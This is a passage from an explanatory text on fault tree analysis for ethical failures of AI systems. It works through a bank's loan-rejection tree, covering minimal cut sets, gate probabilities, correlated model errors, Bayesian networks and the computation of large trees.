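Agreed names don't help with shared causes that lie below the bottom of the tree. NASA's example is a set of identical valves that look like backups for one another, though a single manufacturing defect could disable them all. At the bank, M and R have different names, but the same small team might maintain the monitor and read the files. A staff shortage could then cause both. NASA's second reason for going into more detail applies here, and the analyst should develop M and R until the staff shortage appears under each.

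A bank might replace its human reviewer with a second model. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so redundant models provide less protection than redundant hardware. If both models learned from the same thin data, D would cause both the wrongful rejections and the second model's approval of them. D would then appear under two branches, and D and M together would be enough to cause the top event, which requires D, M and R when the reviewer is human.

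### Deriving the minimal cut sets

Written as logic, the tree has L in two places. The simplification goes as follows:

```
top event = (D or P or F) and (M or L) and (R or L)

(M or L) and (R or L)
   = (M and R) or (M and L) or (L and R) or (L and L)
   = (M and R) or (M and L) or (L and R) or L
   = (M and R) or L

top event = (D or P or F) and (L or (M and R))
```

The first step multiplies out the brackets. The second replaces "L and L" with L, since requiring L twice is the same as requiring it once. The third drops "M and L" and "L and R", because both include L, which is enough on its own.

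Multiplying out the last line gives six minimal cut sets:

| Cause of the wrongful rejections | Set with L | Set with M and R |
|---|---|---|
| Thin training data | D, L | D, M, R |
| Stand-in for age | P, L | P, M, R |
| Drift | F, L | F, M, R |

For larger trees, a table is easier to manage than algebra. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) shows how to use MOCUS, an algorithm that starts with the top event in a single row and replaces each gate with its inputs. An AND gate puts all its inputs in the same row, while an OR gate splits the row into several. In the loan tree, three intermediate events replace the top event in the first row. The three causes of wrongful rejection split that row into three, the monitor's gate brings the total to six rows, and the reviewer's gate brings it to twelve.

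The analyst then removes the redundant rows. Jahanian's example, a safety system with seven basic events, produces seven cut sets and has nothing to remove, but the loan tree has redundant rows. The four rows that contain D are {D, M, R}, {D, M, L}, {D, L, R} and {D, L}. The second and third both contain {D, L}, so they are not minimal. The same happens with P and F, which reduces the twelve rows to six.

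Two events are enough to cause the failure when one of them is L, because L defeats both safeguards at once. An analyst who didn't notice that L was the same event in both places would keep all twelve rows, each with three events, and would wrongly conclude that the bank was safe until three separate things went wrong.

*Planning for Mistakes* contains a fuller version of the train-door tree, which has a similar weak point. The vision system can fail through a wrong prediction, a broken camera or bad lighting, and the pressure sensor can fail through a fault of its own or a crash in the software that reads it. Pairing each vision failure with each sensor failure gives six ways to trap a passenger standing in the door. The tree also has a seventh, in which a human operator uses a manual override to switch off the safety systems. The override bypasses both safeguards, just as L does. The bank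 should ask whether it has an override too, such as a manager's power to suspend monitoring and review during a busy month.

### A published tree for medical AI

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), nuclear medicine researchers at Bern University Hospital, published a tree with much the same shape in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*. It covers a generic process in which an AI system looks for tumours in a scan and physicians use its output to decide on treatment. The top event is that the patient gets the wrong treatment. An OR gate below it joins two possible causes, a wrong prescription and a mistake in carrying out the right one. On the AI branch, an AND gate joins a faulty output to the physicians' failure to notice the error. The faulty output can come from a problem with the input, such as an incomplete data transfer, or from the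 model itself.

Mercolli and colleagues score the risk from an unreliable model at 240, twice as high as any other risk in the process. But they argue from that AND gate that a clinic could compensate by making sure its physicians catch every error, and so could use a model without being able to judge how reliable it is.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, the preprint of the same paper, caution that the physicians' review would be the only step between a failure of the model and harm to the patient. The review may also be a weaker check than it appears in the tree. Their tree leaves some branches undeveloped, so it does not show whether the two inputs to the AND gate share a cause. For example, a badly reconstructed scan could hide a tumour from both the model and the physician. If that event were entered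 under both inputs, the bad scan would be a minimal cut set by itself, and the AND gate would not protect against it.

Mercolli and colleagues also argue that, as a general rule, any quality measure should start at an OR gate, because OR gates let errors through while AND gates are a safety feature. They don't follow this rule consistently, since they later call the AND gate the key component and suggest concentrating the work on the decision it protects.

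The loan tree shows why the rule is hard to use. Every basic event in that tree is directly below an OR gate, so the rule doesn't narrow the bank's choice among the six. The cut sets are more helpful, and the next table shows what would remain of them if the bank could make one event impossible.

| Event eliminated | Minimal cut sets left | Events in the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 3 |
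| M alone, or R alone | 3 | 2 |
| D, P or F alone | 4 | 2 |

Eliminating M removes as many sets as eliminating L, but it removes the longer sets, which already required three events. Only eliminating L ensures that three things must go wrong for the bank to have a failure. The ranking still doesn't account for how likely each event is.

The rule works better after simplification. In "L or (M and R)", L passes through the OR gate by itself, while M and R must occur together. An analyst who looks for OR gates where a single event bypasses an AND gate will find the weak point. But in the original drawing L appears under two OR gates that look no worse than the third, so the analyst has to do the algebra before the rule is useful.

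### Acting on the cut sets

A designer can eliminate one of the events in a minimal cut set, so that the set can no longer occur, or add an event, so that more has to go wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* finds that adding an event is more common in practice. In Kang's example, the designer of a car that keeps itself in its lane adds an infrared sensor, so that two sensors have to fail instead of one. Elimination is sometimes possible, though. In the train-door tree, the designer can make the door stay open whenever the sensor software stops responding, so a software crash no longer traps anyone.

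The obvious improvement is to eliminate L by recording applicants' ages, hiding them from the model, and letting only the monitor and the reviewer see them. This costs little, but the stored personal data could leak. That risk belongs in a second tree with a privacy failure at the top, and the bank should look at both trees before it decides.

Alternatively, the reviewer could reread every rejected application, whatever the applicant's age. Review would no longer depend on age labels, and the expression would become

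top event = (D or P or F) and (M or L) and R.

There would still be six minimal cut sets, but each would have three members, one of them R. Reviewers would also have several times as many files to read, which makes them more likely to start approving files unread, so the change would probably make R more common.

Buying a second monitor would be a poor choice. It would need the same age labels as the first, so the three two-event sets would remain unchanged.

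The bank could also let rejected applicants appeal to a loan officer who rechecks the file. This adds an event to all six sets, namely that no successful appeal corrects the rejections in time. But applicants who don't know that they met the criteria have no reason to appeal. If hardly anyone appeals, the new event occurs almost every year, and the safeguard prevents almost no failures even though every set is longer. For the appeal to work, the bank would have to tell rejected applicants which criterion they had supposedly failed, so that those who had met it could object.

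## Putting probabilities on the tree

The minimal cut sets show that missing age labels are the bank's weak point, but not whether the top event is likely to happen every few years or once in a century. To estimate that, an analyst gives every basic event a probability for a fixed period and calculates upwards, one gate at a time. The arithmetic is simple, but meaningful probabilities are much harder to find when the events are a model's errors or a bank's own decisions.

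### The formulas for the gates

For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the inputs. For an OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that none of the inputs occurs and subtracts it from 1. With two inputs, the formulas are:

```
P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
P(A or B)  = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))
```

Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that whether one occurs doesn't change the probability of the other. For dependent events, NASA replaces P(B) in the AND formula with the probability of B given that A has occurred. If A and B each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, an AND gate gives 0.01 and an OR gate gives 0.19. If they always occur together, both gates give 0.1. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause therefore overstates the risk at OR gates and understates it at AND gates, where the safeguards are.

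### The loan tree in numbers

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each is the chance that the event occurs within one year.

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| D: training data under-represent older applicants | 0.10 |
| P: a feature stands in for age | 0.05 |
| F: drift | 0.20 |
| M: monitor out of service | 0.05 |
| R: reviewer approves rejections unread | 0.30 |
| L: no age labels | 0.10 |

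The simplified expression for the tree was (D or P or F) and (L or (M and R)), which gives:

```
D or P or F     = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80  = 0.316
M and R         = 0.05 × 0.30             = 0.015
L or (M and R)  = 1 − 0.90 × 0.985        = 0.1135
top event       = 0.316 × 0.1135          = 0.0359
```

On these figures, the bank would wrongly reject too many older applicants, and leave the rejections standing, about once in 28 years.

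Suppose an analyst calculates upward through the original tree without simplifying it first. The monitor's gate (M or L) comes to 0.145 and the reviewer's gate (R or L) to 0.37. Multiplying these together and then by 0.316 gives 0.0170, less than half the correct figure, because the calculation treats L as two independent events that would both have to happen.

A common shortcut is to multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results:

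| Cause of the wrongful rejections | Set with L | Set with M and R |
|---|---|---|
| Thin training data | 0.0100 | 0.00150 |
| Stand-in for age | 0.0050 | 0.00075 |
| Drift | 0.0200 | 0.00300 |

The total is 0.0403, about 12 percent too high, because a year in which two sets occur counts twice. If the probabilities of the individual sets are right, the sum is an upper bound. NASA considers it accurate when most basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and much fault tree software uses it as standard. The sum becomes less accurate as failures become more common. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, a system with ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1, has a 65 percent chance of failing, but the sum is 100 percent.

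This is still a safer mistake than counting L twice, because it makes the bank look slightly worse than it is. The exact calculation takes more work as trees grow, but a computer can do it instantly for a tree this size.

### Ranking the remedies

The bank can also use probabilities to compare changes that the cut sets could rank only roughly. The next table shows the probability of the top event, initially 0.0359, after each of several changes.

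| Change | New probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate L by recording ages and keeping them from the model | 0.0047 | 87% |
| Review every rejected application, with R unchanged | 0.0137 | 62% |
| Halve F, for example by retraining more often | 0.0262 | 27% |
| Buy a second, independent monitor | 0.0318 | 11% |
| Halve R | 0.0337 | 6% |

Eliminating L helps far more than the other changes, which agrees with the cut sets. The 87 percent does not depend on D, P or F, because their combined probability multiplies the result both before and after the change, so it cancels out. A bank that did not know how often its model goes wrong could still calculate the percentage gain from keeping age labels, provided it knew L, M and R.

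The second row helps show whether reviewing every rejection would still be worthwhile if the extra files made R more common, which the cut sets left open. With these figures, reviewing every rejection reduces the risk as long as the probability of R stays below 0.78. A manager might not know whether it would rise to 0.4 or 0.6, but could be fairly confident that it would stay below 0.78.

Halving the probability of R barely helps, although R is the most likely event in the tree, because R contributes only in years when the monitor is also out of service and the age labels are present. If the bank had targeted the most frequent problem, it would have chosen the least effective remedy in the table.

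### Errors that cluster on certain people

These calculations treat a model's failure like the failure of a machine part. *Planning for Mistakes* contrasts models with train axles. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much protection a spare provides. A model usually makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, and its mistakes tend to concentrate on certain kinds of input or certain groups of people.

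Suppose the vision model in the train door has the same flaw as the obstacle detector that is 99.99 percent accurate but misses wheelchair users. If one passenger in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, and the model misses all of these passengers and nobody else, its average error rate is 0.0001. If the pressure sensor fails one time in 1,000, the AND gate gives an average chance of one in ten million that a door closes on a passenger in the doorway. That average is correct, but the chance is one in 1,000 for passengers in wheelchairs, which is 10,000 times higher, and zero for everyone else.

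This matters especially for a tree about discrimination, where the question is whether some people bear more of the errors than others. The bank's top event specifies a group, which helps, but "applicants aged 65 or over" may contain a smaller group, such as widows living on a survivor's pension, who receive most of the wrongful rejections. A probability for the whole group would also conceal this.

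### Safeguards that fail together

If the bank replaced its reviewer with a second model, multiplying the two models' error rates would be a mistake unless their errors were independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers accept the same false claim:

```
P(both wrong) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))
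```

Here p1 and p2 are the checkers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, independent checkers are both wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims. If the weaker checker also makes every error that the better one makes, they are both wrong on 5 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 language models on five sets of true and false statements. The average correlation between the errors in the models' written answers was 0.25. In the example, that correlation raises the joint error rate to about 2.1 percent, four times the result of multiplying the two individual error rates.

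Using a second model from a different developer helped surprisingly little. When the researchers read each model's judgement from its internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. With different families, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the same activity it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Joint errors come partly from this correlation and partly from each model's own error rate.

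Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the loan example in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They had 20 language models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They then simulated employers who each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, all of them would reject about 0.3 percent of applicants. In the simulation, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview.

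Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the models were right to agree about them. But the models also shared errors. In a separate multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so using better models may make the independence assumption less accurate.

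A human reviewer is probably closer to independent than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, the human figure is for people working separately, while the bank's reviewer sees the model's decision before judging the file, and a reviewer who tends to accept that decision will repeat many of the model's mistakes.

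Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. Standards for checking software cover the checking organisation's technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), two organisations can be independent in all three ways and still have the same blind spots because they license the same model or train on the same public data.

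A second safeguard can still help even if it tends to fail together with the first. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat, with AI coding agents, of a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and their versions tended to fail on the same inputs. At least two of the 48 agent-written programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking a majority vote among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The AND gate was still useful, but multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would have overstated how much it helped.

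Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. The bank's written lending criteria can cause shared failures in the same way. If they don't explain how to treat income from a foreign pension, the model, the reviewer and the underwriter whose recheck supplies the monitor's data may all reject the same qualified applicants.

### Ethical events without failure records

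A manufacturer can test a thousand sensors and count how many fail, but the bank has only one lending model, which it changes every so often, and one set of staff review habits. Suppose it looks back over ten years and finds that the gap exceeded the limit in three of them. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly probability then runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Even that assumes the model and the applicants were similar throughout the ten years.

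Some ethical events are barely chance events. L has a probability of 0.10 in the example, but a bank either records dates of birth or it doesn't. If it has deleted them, L has already happened, and the top event has a probability of 0.316. If it has them and keeps them all year, the probability is 0.0047. The overall figure of 0.0359 is a weighted average of the two and is not the probability for either bank. D is also barely a chance event, since the bank fixed the number of older applicants in the training data when it built the model, and anyone with access to the data can count them.

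NASA advises analysts to model events only down to the level for which data exist, and quotes the analysts' maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty". The bank would follow this advice by replacing D, P and F with the single event X, the failure of the model as a whole, whenever it wants a probability. NASA also calls probabilities of one in a billion or less "fictitious", because they generally mean the analyst has missed a more likely way for the failure to happen. An analyst can easily produce such a figure by simply multiplying the failure rates of safeguards, since five that each fail one time in 100 give one chance in ten billion.

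### Histograms in place of single probabilities

Engineers working on self-driving vehicles have a partial answer to these problems. Noah Carlson argued in Edge Case Research's conference presentation *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) that a single failure probability is fine for hardware but not for software or machine-learned components. Carlson proposed giving each basic event a histogram showing how often each possible failure rate appears in the data.

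The procedure goes like this:

1. The team keeps a list of hazards and builds a fault tree for each.
2. It collects simulated and real driving data for the basic events and records the time between violations, meaning how long the vehicle runs before a measure crosses its safety limit.
3. A computer draws one value at random from each histogram and calculates up the tree with the ordinary gate formulas.
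4. It repeats this many times, and the results form a histogram for the top event and for each intermediate event.
5. The team improves the vehicle until the expected failure rate is low enough for the length of its missions.

For example, suppose the bank in the loan tree thinks F is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, instead of exactly 0.20. The top event then has a probability of either 0.021 or 0.050. The average is still 0.0359, but the bank can now see that drift alone could more than double its risk, so it would be worth finding out which value is right.

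The method also gives a team something to check before the top event happens. Collisions are rare, but missed objects and late braking are common enough to count. Edge Case Research recommends comparing the histograms from simulation with those from the road using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A large divergence shows where the simulator is misleading. After release, the team can use the same measure to compare the conditions the vehicle meets with those it was designed for.

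Carlson listed several limits. The results depend heavily on the quality of the fault trees, which may omit conditions that nobody thought of. There is no agreed threshold for how low the divergence must be for a system to count as safe. Using the time between violations is only one way to build the histograms, and there may be better ones.

Another limit is that if the computer draws from each histogram separately, it treats the events as independent, however wide the histograms are. The data are also harder to get outside driving. A test vehicle produces new readings every second, while the bank learns its gap once a year. The bank could build a useful histogram for monitor outages, which are logged, but not for the chance that it will decide to stop recording ages.

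### A Bayesian network in place of the gates

Dependence is easier to represent in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. Any fault tree can become such a network. Under the rules in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025), each event becomes a node, each basic event keeps its probability, and each gate becomes a table. The table for an AND gate has a 1 where all the inputs occur and a 0 everywhere else. The resulting network gives the same answer as the tree, but it becomes more useful when the analyst adds arrows or changes the tables.

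For example, the analyst can add a node for a staff shortage in the team behind the monitor and the reviews, with arrows to M and R. Suppose the team is short of staff in half of all years, with these probabilities:

| | M | R |
|---|---|---|
| Staff shortage | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| No shortage | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average over all years | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The averages are the same as before, but the probability that M and R occur together is now 0.023 instead of 0.015. The probability of the top event rises only slightly, from 0.0359 to 0.0381, because L causes most of the risk. But once the bank has eliminated L, the remaining risk is 0.0073 instead of 0.0047, which is more than 50% higher.

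The network also lets the bank update its estimates. If the monitor goes out of service, the probability that the team is short of staff rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the probability that the reviewer is approving rejections unread rises from 30 to 46 percent. A manager who sees the monitor fail should therefore also check on the reviewer, which the ordinary tree gives no reason to do.

The tables can contain probabilities between zero and one. The original tree assumed that staff who receive an alert always act on it, but the analyst could enter a 10 percent chance that they don't. Events can also have more than two states. This solves a problem with the loan tree's OR gate, which misses cases where two causes each widen the gap by three points and together break the five-point limit. In a network, thin training data could have no effect, a small effect or a large one, and the table could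 record that two small effects together cause a failure.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, compared a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network for a vehicle that combines two sensors to detect objects. Heavy traffic and hidden objects were independent events in the fault tree, whereas heavy traffic made hidden objects more likely in the network. They then ranked the conditions by how much a change in each one's probability would affect the chance of missing an object. Hidden objects came third of four in the tree and first in the network, so a team relying on the tree might have worked on the wrong problem.

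In the tree, eliminating heavy traffic would also have made failure impossible, because it would have disabled one input to an AND gate. In the network, it made failure only about 3.6 times less likely. These figures come from made-up data that resemble a real system, and Gansch and colleagues leave a test on real data to future work. The comparison shows that dependence can change a ranking, but not how often it does so in practice.

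Converting a fault tree to a network doesn't improve poor data. Dai and Kantarci built a fault tree for collisions of self-driving vehicles, assigned failure rates to its basic events at random so that the total was 100 failures per billion hours, and analysed the resulting network. They conclude that the perception system contributes most to the risk, with about 46 of the 100 failures. But 18 basic events in their tree can cause a collision by themselves, and eight of these belong to perception. Dividing the 100 failures equally among the 18 would give perception about 44. The finding therefore mostly reflects how many basic events they included for each part of the vehicle.

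Filling in the tables takes the most work. Gansch and Adee (2023) point out in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* that a table grows exponentially with the number of causes. If D, P and F each have two states, the table for the model's failure has eight rows. With three states each it has 27, and a fourth such cause raises that to 81. Few of the bank's staff could give a sensible probability that the model fails in a year with thin data that has a small effect, a strong stand-in for age and moderate drift. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows but to take the probabilities from data, because people's probability estimates are prone to bias. Those data don't exist for most ethical events.

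Analysts of other AI risks have made similar choices. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) prefers Bayesian networks to fault trees partly because analysts can enter ranges and need no record of past disasters, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that large networks are hard to compute and to fill in. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses both methods, with fault trees to give early indications of risk and a network for the final validation. That order would suit the bank too, because drawing the tree takes little work and the cut sets show which few dependences would be worth modelling.

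### When to stop at the cut sets

*Planning for Mistakes* advises designers to use the cut sets to add protection, without trying to predict how often a model will go wrong. This is good advice for most ethical failures, but it leaves out a modest use for numbers in testing whether a decision depends on them.

*PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal language for asking such questions about a fault tree. An analyst can leave a probability blank and ask for which values a statement is true. For the loan tree, the analyst could ask how probable L must be for eliminating it to reduce the risk more than halving F does. With the other figures as given, the answer is above about 0.6 percent, or above about 2 percent if M and R overlap as much as their probabilities allow. A bank that has ever considered deleting dates of birth can be fairly sure that L's probability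 is above both thresholds, so it can act on L without deciding whether that probability is 5 percent or 20.

If every plausible value leads to the same remedy, the bank should report the cut sets and the remedy and leave out the probability of the top event. It should do the same when an important event is really a decision, or when nobody has measured how often the safeguards fail together. Both of these conditions hold in the loan tree. The figure of 3.6 percent a year comes from multiplying six guesses, so publishing it would wrongly suggest that the bank had measured its risk of discrimination.

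A probability is worth giving when records support it and somebody needs it to make a choice. The bank could count the monitor's outages over several years to decide whether to pay for a backup. It could measure R by slipping a few obviously qualified applicants into the rejected files and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the bank ran this test both with the monitor running and with it down, it would also learn whether M and R tend to occur together. Those figures would describe particular safeguards, and the bank could check them again the following year.

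## When the tree has too many events and gates

A large tree can cause several problems that CSIRO's warning about size doesn't distinguish. Software may be unable to compute the tree's cut sets or probability, a team may not have time to build it, or people may be unable to check it once it's built. Each problem needs its own remedy, because a tree that is easy to compute can still be far too big to check.

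### Computing the result

Suppose a tree has an AND gate at the top, five OR gates below it and ten basic events under each OR gate, with no event appearing twice. The tree has only 50 basic events and six gates, but it has 100,000 minimal cut sets, because each cut set contains one event from each group of ten and there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 ways to choose them. A sixth OR gate with ten events would bring the total to a million. For the original tree, MOCUS, the row-by-row method, would fill a table with 100,000 rows, and an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need about seven working weeks to read it.

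Computers can avoid this by not listing the sets. Fault tree programs commonly turn the tree into a binary decision diagram, which checks the basic events one at a time in a fixed order and stops as soon as the answer is certain. For the loan tree, the diagram amounts to these instructions:

| Check | If it has occurred | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| D: thin training data | Go to L | Go to P |
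| P: stand-in for age | Go to L | Go to F |
| F: drift | Go to L | No top event |
| L: no age labels | Top event | Go to M |
| M: monitor out of service | Go to R | No top event |
| R: rejections approved unread | Top event | No top event |

The diagram has six nodes, one for each row. The program calculates the probability from the bottom row up, weighting the two outcomes of each check by how likely they are. R gives 0.30, M gives 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, and L gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.1135. The top row comes to 0.0359, the same as before. L isn't double counted because the diagram checks it at most once.

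In the 50-event tree, the program goes through the first ten events until it finds one that has occurred, then moves on to the next ten. If it finds none in even one group, the top event can't happen. This takes one node for each basic event, so 50 nodes and two end points hold the same information as 100,000 cut sets.

The order of the checks affects the size of the diagram. If the program took one event from each group in turn, it would have to keep track of which groups already had an event, and the diagram would grow to about 700 nodes. With more groups, a bad order quickly requires much more computation.

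*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) summarizes the known worst-case results. If no event repeats, the ordinary gate formulas give the probability in time proportional to the size of the tree. With repeated events the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree. A binary decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, although it rarely does in practice. Finding the best order in which to check the events is also NP-hard.

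The method that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proposes suits trees with few repeated events. It keeps each repeated event as a letter until the calculation has passed the last gate where it could cause double counting. In the loan tree, the monitor's gate becomes 0.05 + 0.95L and the reviewer's gate becomes 0.30 + 0.70L. Multiplying them gives:

```
0.015 + 0.32L + 0.665L²
```

L² means "L and L", which is the same as L, so the expression simplifies to 0.015 + 0.985L. Setting L to 0.10 gives 0.1135 again. As long as the number of repeated events stays below some fixed limit, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

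Published tests suggest that an ethics team is unlikely to reach the limits of the software. In *BDDs Strike Back*, Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) compared their own program with two existing ones on 215 standard fault trees, including trees for railway stations and for fire sprinklers in shopping centres, and found it competitive. The trees had up to 1,567 basic events and up to 1,622 gates. If the bank joined 24 trees with 50 basic events each, none shared, the combined tree would have 1,200 basic events. That is within the range tested, though size alone doesn't determine how hard a tree is to compute.

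An analyst who wants only the most probable minimal cut set doesn't need the full list either. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020* (2020) turns the tree into a weighted logical formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Finding the most probable set is also hard in the worst case.

### Shortcuts and their errors

People still want to read cut sets, so a program may shorten the list by discarding any set whose probability is below a cutoff. If each event in the 50-event tree has a probability of 0.01, every minimal cut set has a probability of one in ten billion. A cutoff of one in a billion then removes all 100,000 sets and gives an estimate of zero for the top event, whose true probability is about eight in a million.

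The same thing can happen in the small loan tree, where a cutoff of 0.004 removes the three sets that contain M and R. The remaining sets add up to 0.035, slightly less than the true 0.0359, so the sum is no longer an upper bound. The error becomes more serious when the bank later eliminates L. This removes every set left on the shortened list, so the bank would conclude that the risk was gone, although a probability of 0.0047 remains. To avoid this, the analyst should add up the discarded probabilities and go back to the full tree after every design change.

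Probability cutoffs are especially doubtful for ethical events, since a set may fall below the cutoff only because somebody guessed 0.01 rather than 0.05. The analyst could instead discard sets by length, such as those with five or more events. This requires no probabilities, but it again removes the entire 50-event tree, and a long set can be quite likely if its events share a cause.

Another shortcut is to split the tree into modules, analyse each one separately and replace it with a single basic event. Nicoletti and colleagues define a module as an event that lies on every path between the events below it and the rest of the tree. "Model wrongly rejects too many older applicants" is a module because D, P and F feed nothing else. "Monitor fails to reveal the gap" is not a module because L also feeds the reviewer's gate. The analyst can fix this by adding an intermediate event, "both safeguards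 fail", above the monitor and the reviewer. This new event is a module with a probability of 0.1135, and multiplying that by the model event's probability of 0.316 gives the correct result.

If the events are independent, splitting a tree into true modules introduces no error. Treating the monitor and the reviewer as separate modules would repeat the mistake of counting L twice. Software can check whether part of a tree meets the definition of a module, but it can't detect a shared cause that is missing from the tree.

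### Twenty-four trees for one bank

Building the trees is a bigger problem. In *Fault Trees from Data*, Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga (2019) call the effort of building them a key bottleneck. Experts usually build trees by hand, although industrial trees often contain thousands of gates.

For ethical failures, the number of trees may matter more than the size of any one tree. CSIRO connects the method to eight principles. The bank makes three kinds of decision about each applicant: whether to lend, how much to lend and what interest to charge. If each combination of principle and decision has its own top event, the bank needs 24 trees. If it also checks fairness separately for five groups of applicants, it needs 36. Some combinations may not need a tree, but somebody has to consider them before leaving them out.

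These trees would share many causes. Missing age labels can hide unfair interest rates as well as unfair rejections, and a monitor that is out of service could appear in most of the fairness trees. When the bank changes the monitor, someone has to find and correct every copy of M. If the model appears in all 24 trees and the bank retrains it every quarter, keeping the trees up to date takes 96 checks a year.

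### Trees made from components

Component fault trees reduce the copying. Engineers draw a small tree for each part of the system, with ports where failures come in from other parts and go out to them. They then connect the ports the way the design connects the parts. The result holds the same information as an ordinary fault tree, but each part's failures are in one place.

At the bank, the customer records would be one component, and its failure "no age labels" would be an input to both the monitor and the reviewer. The analyst would enter L once. If the bank later started recording ages, editing that component would update every tree that used it.

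Marc Zeller of Siemens extended this method to machine learning. His 2023 conference presentation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, describes the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree, which includes deficiencies alongside faults. A deficiency is a weakness in a part combined with a condition that triggers it. In the train door, the weakness could be a vision model trained on few pictures of wheelchairs, and the trigger could be a wheelchair user in the doorway. This suits ethical failures better than an ordinary list of broken parts does, because a deficiency can cause harm without anything breaking.

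Siemens tried the method on a small rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. The rover measures distance with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a neural network and combines the two results. The engineers analysed two hazards, collisions and unintended stops. They added a tree element for each component to the existing design model, which kept the analysis consistent with the design. Zeller reports that different experts could write different components, that teams could reuse them in other projects and that the cut sets showed where safeguards were missing.

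The presentation also lists open problems. A model can have several top events, but they make it more complex, and there was no method yet for assigning probabilities to deficiencies. Zeller describes machine-learned systems as hard to break down into blocks that people can understand, which limits the use of a component method inside the neural network.

Nobody seems to have measured how much work component trees save. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) compares them with classic fault trees on two industrial systems, but leaves empirical evidence to future work. Component trees plausibly save work on causes such as missing labels, which stay the same from one tree to the next. The saving will be smaller for ethical events, because the model component would need a separate output for each kind of unfair decision.

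Fairness can also fail across components, because small gaps add up. If the model and a reviewer both slightly favour younger applicants, each could stay within the five-point limit and pass on no failure, even though the bank as a whole exceeds the limit. Someone still has to define a fairness failure for the whole process, work that dividing the system into components was supposed to reduce.

### Trees generated from designs and records

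If the design exists as a model, software can derive some of the tree from it. In *ArChes*, Zeller, Höfig and Schwinn (2021) generate component fault trees from the charts that engineers use to specify control software. This saves manual work and lets engineers check an early, hand-drawn analysis against the detailed design. A similar tool at the bank could find L by tracing the monitor and the reviewer back to the same date-of-birth field. It couldn't find R, because no design specifies that the reviewer will approve rejections unread.

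*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of tools that generates attack-fault trees for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. These trees combine accidental failures with deliberate attacks. In the paper's example, a drone searches fields for hidden animals before the harvest, and the top event is the drone flying into a person. The drone can lose its control messages because of a poor connection or because an attacker floods the network with traffic.

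The tools build the attack branches from public databases of software vulnerabilities and take the probabilities from a published score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability. They attach these branches to the fault tree and calculate the risk. The drone's planning software can then respond, for instance by sending the drone back to its starting point. Because the tools work from the current configuration, they can update the tree when the system changes. In the team's tests this was fast enough to be practical, and experts at a workshop considered the tools relevant to their work.

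That would help with the bank's 96 checks, but SAFT-GT automates the part of the work where the bank needs help least. Engineers still draw the fault tree by hand. The tools also include a loss of confidentiality only if it can make the system fail, but a leak of applicants' financial records would be an ethical failure even if lending continued normally. And the bank has no equivalent of the vulnerability databases. It would need one that lists the ways lending can become unfair and how likely each one is.

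Another approach is to learn the tree from records of past failures. Linard and colleagues wrote a program that starts with two simple trees, one with all the basic events under an AND gate and one with all of them under an OR gate. It then makes random changes, such as switching a gate or moving a branch, and keeps the trees that best match the records. In their experiments it was more than 99 percent accurate.

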